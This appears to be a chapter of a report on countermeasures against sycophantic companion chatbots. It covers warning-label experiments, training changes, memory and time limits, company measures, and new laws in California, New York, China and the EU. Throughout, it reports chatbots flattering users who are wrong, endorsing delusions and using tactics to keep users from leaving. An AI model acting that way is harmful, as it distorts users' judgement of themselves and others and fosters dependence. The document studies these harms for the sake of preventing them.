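In the formula for a month's harm, a countermeasure can reduce the number of conversations about quarrels ($n$), the share in which the chatbot flatters ($p$) or the effect of each flattering conversation ($e$). It can also increase the share of the effect that other people undo ($c$). Warnings are mainly meant to reduce $e$, changes in training reduce $p$, and time limits reduce $n$. Researchers have tested few countermeasures on people and hardly any on people attached to a chatbot.

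### A banner above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran the main test of warnings. All 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with the same flattering version of GPT-4o for eight turns. A quarter saw no label. The others saw one of three banners for the whole conversation:

- **AI label:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
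- **Flattery label:** The chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Harm label:** The flattery label, plus a sentence saying that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows how each group differed from the group without a label, in standard deviations.

| Banner | Moral trust | Seems objective | Would use again | In the right | Willing to repair |
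|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Flattery label | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Harm label | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

None of the changes in the last two columns was significant. The explicit labels made people trust the chatbot a little less, but did not reliably change what they thought of their own conduct. No label changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt.

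The experiment doesn't prove that labels have no effect. The researchers decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if its 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Neither explicit label met this standard for the sense of being right, since the intervals extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to repair, the harm label met the standard and the flattery label narrowly missed it.

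Any benefit is still small compared with the effect of flattery. If the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations is 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat study, people were 1.04 points more certain that they were right after flattery than after criticism.

The contrast between perception and influence is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The harm label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the sense of being right by 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The contrast is clearer for willingness to repair, where the harm label's effect was close to zero.

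### Why a warning may not help

A warning that people believed ought to have a large effect. Suppose the man who called his sister selfish thinks it equally likely that he was right or wrong. A fair adviser would side with him 80% of the time if he was right and 20% of the time if he was wrong. If he takes the chatbot for a fair adviser, its agreement should raise his confidence from 50% to 80%. If a banner convinces him that there is an even chance that the chatbot agrees with everybody, the same agreement should raise it only to 60%:

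$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1}{(0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1) + (0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1)} = 0.6$$

The warning would remove two thirds of the effect. The real banners removed far less, perhaps because few participants believed the banners applied to their own conversation. Perceived objectivity fell by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The experiment may therefore mostly show that a banner fails to convince people that a chatbot is biased. It is weaker evidence that flattery works on people who already believe the chatbot is biased.

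Ibrahim and colleagues offer a related explanation, the "third-person effect", in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. They also suggest that flattery may work through feelings, which the labels left unchanged. In the three-week trial of sycophantic AI, feeling understood explained more of the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice than anything else the researchers measured.

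A banner also doesn't change the content of the replies. The man wouldn't learn from it that his chatbot left out his sister's night shift, and the arguments on his side may sound just as good. Labels from fact-checkers do reduce belief in false stories, but they are attached to a particular claim. With a general banner, users still have to work out which replies are flattery.

Marvel and Ju's study of political discussions, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, also found that warnings did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident. Warnings might still reduce harm by reducing $n$, since the explicit labels made people slightly less inclined to return to the chatbot. Nobody checked whether they did return less. All the participants were also new to this chatbot, and labels may have less effect on someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year.

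### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Many laws require a simpler message telling users that they are talking to a machine. This matters when people might otherwise think they are talking to a person. In a 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin and colleagues, people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as coming from an AI. The AI label had no such effect in the banner experiment, presumably because everyone already knew they were using a chatbot.

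Most people with a companion chatbot know that it doesn't have a human mind. Freire and colleagues argue that knowing this may not be enough to stop people responding as if it did. They call the impression "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud, which people still see when they know the cloud is water vapour.

The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that reminders could even do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so won't judge them or gossip. Repeatedly telling an isolated person that their companion isn't real could remind them how alone they are, possibly when they have turned to it in distress.

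This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. Separation distress is a mark of attachment, and a reminder draws attention to a kind of separation. The banner experiment found no sign that the AI label made people feel less cared for, but its participants had no bond with the AI. The maker of a companion app could test the idea directly by showing reminders to a random half of its established users and comparing the two groups' moods.

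Reminders are better justified for users who believe that a chatbot is conscious, because they hold the belief a reminder is meant to correct. All 19 people in Moore and colleagues' chat logs seemed to believe this. But someone with a delusion is by definition unlikely to be persuaded by a pop-up. A kind reply from the chatbot may work better. In Kim and colleagues' study, the chatbot that said AI has no feelings was also warm, and children trusted it only slightly less than the one that claimed to care.

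### Training warmth and agreement apart

A developer can reduce $p$ by training the model to flatter less. This helps every user, including those who ignore warnings and those nobody has identified as vulnerable.

Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from making agreement more common. The developer subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing replies to cancel their advantage. In the earlier example, a one-point penalty keeps the model endorsing the false belief 20% of the time, the same rate as before this stage of training. The correction doesn't remove the flattery the model started with. The developer also needs a way to recognise unwarranted agreement, because a penalty on all agreement would lower the score of replies that agree with users who are right.

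The main drawback is that a more candid model may also become colder. Pulipaka and colleagues saw this when they told models to put accuracy first, and the "cold" fine-tuning in the *Nature* study suggests that style and accuracy are linked in training. But a reply can be both warm and accurate, and Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly critic was about as persuasive as a machine-like one. Developers could therefore train on examples that are both warm and candid, like the second reply in the birthday example. It is not known whether such a model would stay candid after months of affectionate conversation.

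### Human-like language and memory

Other design changes try to weaken users' attachment to the chatbot. A chatbot that doesn't claim feelings, a private life or a special relationship should attract less attachment, and so perhaps fewer conversations. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports the claim about attachment, although the difference was small and well-being didn't change. There is little evidence that human-like language makes each flattering answer more persuasive, so removing it probably does little to reduce $e$.

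The average user would probably lose little if chatbots stopped claiming to have feelings, because readers in Anthis and colleagues' studies disliked such claims. People who enjoy fiction and role-play would lose more, because characters need emotions. Stricter versions of the idea quickly become awkward. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), an early version of a bill that has since become law, would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" when talking to minors, but the legislature dropped this rule.

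Better evidence supports limiting memory, since switching it off made the models in *PersistBench* less sycophantic. But a chatbot without memory can't detect that a user has had the same quarrel with four different people, or that someone who sounds cheerful today mentioned suicide yesterday.

A more precise fix would be to store the chatbot's corrections too, which the notes in Bensal and colleagues' tests tended to omit. If the man's chatbot stored "he called his sister selfish, but she had told him about the shift", it would have a reason not to side with him next month. No one seems to have tested this on real users.

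### Breaks, questions and referrals

Time limits aim to reduce $n$, the number of conversations. If a limit cut the attached user's monthly conversations about quarrels from 20 to 10 and changed nothing else, the unwarranted conviction would fall from 5 points to 2.5. Reminders to take a break are gentler, but no published evidence shows that they change how long companion users stay.

The thresholds are also high. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after two or three hours would rarely have appeared. Some people in sessions that long may be in a delusional spiral, where an interruption could help. But a hard limit could cut off a frightened person mid-conversation or send them to another company's app.

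It is easier to justify removing the tactics that some AI companions use to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, because a plain farewell would not take away anything users wanted.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could interview users before it validates their point of view. If the man's chatbot asked whether his sister had given a reason for missing dinner, he might mention the night shift. Both he and the chatbot would then have the relevant fact, which would reduce both $p$ and $e$. But he could also leave the shift out again, and if the questions never led to a verdict, he might take the chatbot's silence as approval. The idea needs a trial that compares questions followed by a verdict with a verdict alone.

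Referring users to other people raises $c$. If friends undid three quarters of the effect of flattery instead of half, the remaining harm would halve. Companies and lawmakers have focused on referring people to crisis lines, which is sensible when someone is in danger but irrelevant to most quarrels. A chatbot could also ask whether the user has talked to anyone who knows both sides. There is no good evidence on how often users would follow such advice, and it would do little for people who have nobody to ask.

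### Changing a companion that people rely on

Any of these changes can hurt people who are already attached to a chatbot. Users grieved when Replika and OpenAI altered or withdrew chatbots without warning. A sudden change also makes flattery harder to give up, because the user loses comfort and praise at the same time.

Companies can reduce this harm by giving advance notice and keeping both versions available for a period. When OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it announced the date about two weeks ahead and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. For a service with 800 million weekly users, even that could be several hundred thousand people. Two weeks is also short compared with the time some of them had spent forming a bond with the model, and no trial has tested whether a longer transition reduces distress.

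The risk of changing an AI companion abruptly is a reason to make new companions candid from the start. It is a weaker reason to leave existing ones unchanged, because they would keep flattering their users while more people became attached to them.

### What the companies have done

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025 and parental controls the following month. In October it said it had trained an updated GPT-5 to discourage emotional reliance. In OpenAI's example, a user prefers talking to AI over people, and the chatbot replies that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not replace them. In a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, 97% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 50% for the previous version.

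This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed and scored the test itself, and the test measures the model's replies, not whether users became less dependent. GPT-5 also did fairly well in CoMPASS, an independent test, but it withheld many of its critical verdicts in Li and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues may have used a version without the update. Another possible explanation is that a model can learn to discourage dependence without learning to criticise.

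Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 on automated tests of sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. It also ran a harder test, in which the new models took over conversations where an earlier Claude had already been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic attributed the pattern partly to a trade-off with warmth, and said that Haiku's pushback could feel excessive.

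The second result matters more for attached users because they have long histories with a chatbot. A model that rarely starts flattering may still continue once it has begun. The result also fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier delusional messages strongly predict its later ones.

Character.AI took the most drastic step in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after limiting them to two hours a day. The ban ends flattery of known minors on its site, but teenagers may lie about their age or move to another service.

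### California

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, was the state's first law on the subject. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

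SB 243 has no rule on flattery. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version would have required reasonable steps against manipulative tactics that keep people engaged, and reminders every three hours for adults as well as minors. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots. A later analysis for the California Legislature quotes him as wanting to protect children without a measure that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether".

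The replacement was SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The final votes were 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Lecher's (2026) *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* reports that Newsom signed the bill, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September 2026. Its main rules apply from 1 July 2027 and replace SB 243's rules for users known to be minors.

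The text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
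- discouraging breaks, or discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult

By default, the chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next. A child can use it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit covers all of one operator's companion chatbots, but not those of other operators.

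The rule on memory has exceptions, including one for information needed to keep the child safe. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI welcomed the law's preservation of "responsible uses of memory". If a child seems to be in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the operator must notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If the operator learns that the conversations have caused serious self-harm, it must tell a parent where practicable.

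### New York

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* discusses SB 243 alongside New York's first companion law, which took effect in November 2025. The New York law requires a crisis protocol. Users must also be told at the start of an interaction, and every three hours afterward, that they aren't talking to a human. Unlike SB 243's timed reminder, this notice is for adults too.

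Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader law for minors on 28 October 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The law, S9051B, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers almost any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including ChatGPT. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

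The law bans "flattery or sycophancy" towards a minor outright, while the first version banned it only if the chatbot prioritized it over the user's safety. The law also bans chatbots from claiming human emotions or a personal relationship, giving personal opinions, making emotional appeals, encouraging the user to self-isolate, and asking emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user.

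Some of these bans could conflict. Suppose the man in the birthday example were 16. The chatbot would not be allowed to flatter him, but "I think you were unfair to her" could count as a banned personal opinion. A cautious operator would have the chatbot give no verdict, which he may take as approval. The ban on unprompted emotional questions could also stop the chatbot from asking how his sister had reacted. An operator could probably avoid both problems with careful wording, such as "she had told you about the shift, so calling her selfish was unfair".

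The memory rule has a similar problem. A chatbot must not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago. Unlike California's rule, this one has no stated safety exception, so a chatbot might have to ignore suicidal thoughts that a minor disclosed the day before.

The law also does not define sycophancy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the broad wording leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Even researchers who study sycophancy disagreed widely about which behaviours count in the survey by Ye and colleagues. California's narrower wording covers excessive praise, so it probably does not cover an answer such as "Yes, the message was justified", which contains no praise. Answers of this kind made participants in the study by Cheng and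 colleagues less willing to apologise.

The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would effectively ban minors from useful educational and general-purpose tools. The final law exempts research and technical tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics. It still covers a homework assistant that can also chat about friends, and some companies may find it easier to exclude minors than to comply.

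### Other American states, Congress and the European Union

Most American measures protect only minors. The Oregon Legislature's SB 1546, for example, addresses claims of sentience, simulated romance and chatbots that seem emotionally dependent on the child. A bill before the Virginia General Assembly, SB 796, would require companies to identify users of any age who are becoming emotionally dependent and take reasonable steps to reduce the dependence. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists it as carried over to 2027. BillTrack50's *NY A09317* (2025) describes a New York bill that would require warnings about psychological risks and dependency. The bill was still in committee when the tracker recorded it.

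Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI and that President Trump has warned states not to do it themselves. The GUARD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

The European Union's AI Act has no rule specifically about AI companions. Since February 2025 it has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Ordinary flattery would rarely meet that description. From August 2026 the Act is also due to require providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, but its resolution isn't binding.

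### China

China has the broadest rules for adults. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules cover services that both imitate a person's personality and communication style and sustain emotional interaction. Customer service and question-and-answer tools are exempt, according to Just Security.

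The Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) reports that chatbot providers may not aim to replace social contact or induce dependence. Their chatbots may not produce content that panders excessively to users, induces emotional dependence or damages real relationships. These bans correspond to three parts of the argument about amplification: flattery, the user's bond with the chatbot and the loss of other people's influence.

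Providers must also remind users after two hours of continuous use, show pop-ups when they detect signs of dependence, and intervene when users are in extreme distress, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The rules ban virtual romantic partners and relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

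Dependence, like psychosis, is rare enough that even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. If 0.15% of users were strongly attached, and a detector found 80% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, roughly nine in ten of the people it flagged would not be strongly attached. A pop-up would only annoy most of the people flagged, but cutting off their access would be hard to justify. A dedicated companion app probably has a higher share of attached users, which would make the flags more accurate.

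The rules may also have caused the kind of abrupt change that hurts attached users. Xinhua reports that three major Chinese AI platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, suspended their AI agent features around the time the rules took effect, but it doesn't say how users reacted.

### The rules compared with the evidence

The table compares the main requirements with the relevant tests. The California column describes SB 1119 and the New York column describes S9051B, both of which protect only minors.

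| Measure | California | New York | China | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is AI | Repeated in long sessions | No claims to be human | Required, with pop-ups for dependence | A banner had no detectable effect in one session |
| Less flattery | No disproportionate praise | No flattery or sycophancy | No excessive pandering | Flattery raises certainty in experiments; no test of a legal rule |
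| No claims of feeling | Banned | Banned | No virtual partners or relatives for minors | Slightly less attachment, no change in well-being |
| Less memory | Off by default | Personal matters forgotten after a session or twelve hours | Users control their data | Less sycophancy in tests of models |
| Time | One hour a session, two a day | No limit | Reminder after two hours | No direct test on companion users |

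Notices are the most common requirement and have the least support as a remedy for flattery. They are also the easiest to write and enforce, since a regulator can see whether a notice is displayed. To enforce a ban on flattery, a regulator would have to judge whether praise was deserved, often after hearing only the user's side. A practical alternative would be to test models on many standard cases and limit how often they tell people who were clearly at fault that they did nothing wrong. California's required risk assessments and audits could include such tests, though the law doesn't prescribe them.

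None of these experiments tested minors who were attached to a chatbot, the group that most of the laws protect. Lawmakers may reasonably act before there is evidence from this group, because the possible harm is serious and children can't easily protect themselves. But they could also require companies to introduce changes to randomly chosen groups of users at different times and publish the results.

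### Adults who want a companion that agrees

It may seem paternalistic to stop adults from choosing a flattering chatbot, since they already choose partisan newspapers and indulgent friends. The three-week trial's final study found that many people prefer a flattering chatbot. An adult who keeps using the chatbot after hearing a warning may have decided that comfort is worth the risk.

That defence is weaker if the user doesn't know what they have chosen. A reader of a partisan newspaper usually knows its politics, but Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the flattering chatbot was unbiased. The sister in the birthday example hasn't chosen anything either, and she gets no apology. Respect for a user's autonomy doesn't justify the company in misleading the user about other people.

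One compromise is to make chatbots candid by default and let adults switch on a more supportive style. Unlike a permanent banner, this setting would make the bias explicit when users choose the style. Some of the people most at risk would probably switch it on, so the candid default would protect them least. Limits on endorsing delusions or self-harm should therefore apply in every style.

Age checks affect adults as well. In California, an operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone, so adults could lose their companion's memory and be limited to two hours a day.

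### Users who benefit

Some people are better off with a companion chatbot. Short experiments have found that these chatbots can relieve loneliness, and someone who is housebound or recently widowed may have no better company in the evening. A rule that made the chatbots cold, forgetful or unavailable would take that benefit away from these users, possibly to prevent harm to entirely different people.

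This is a strong objection to banning AI companions, but a weaker one to making them flatter less. If companions relieve loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, a warm and candid companion should still provide most of the benefit.

But nobody has tested this, and some users may feel heard only when the chatbot agrees with them. A trial among people who already use companion chatbots could compare their usual chatbot with an equally warm but more candid one, and track their loneliness and quarrels. Companies would have little reason to keep the flattery if loneliness didn't rise with the candid version, but if it did, regulators would have to weigh the loss of comfort against users' better judgement.
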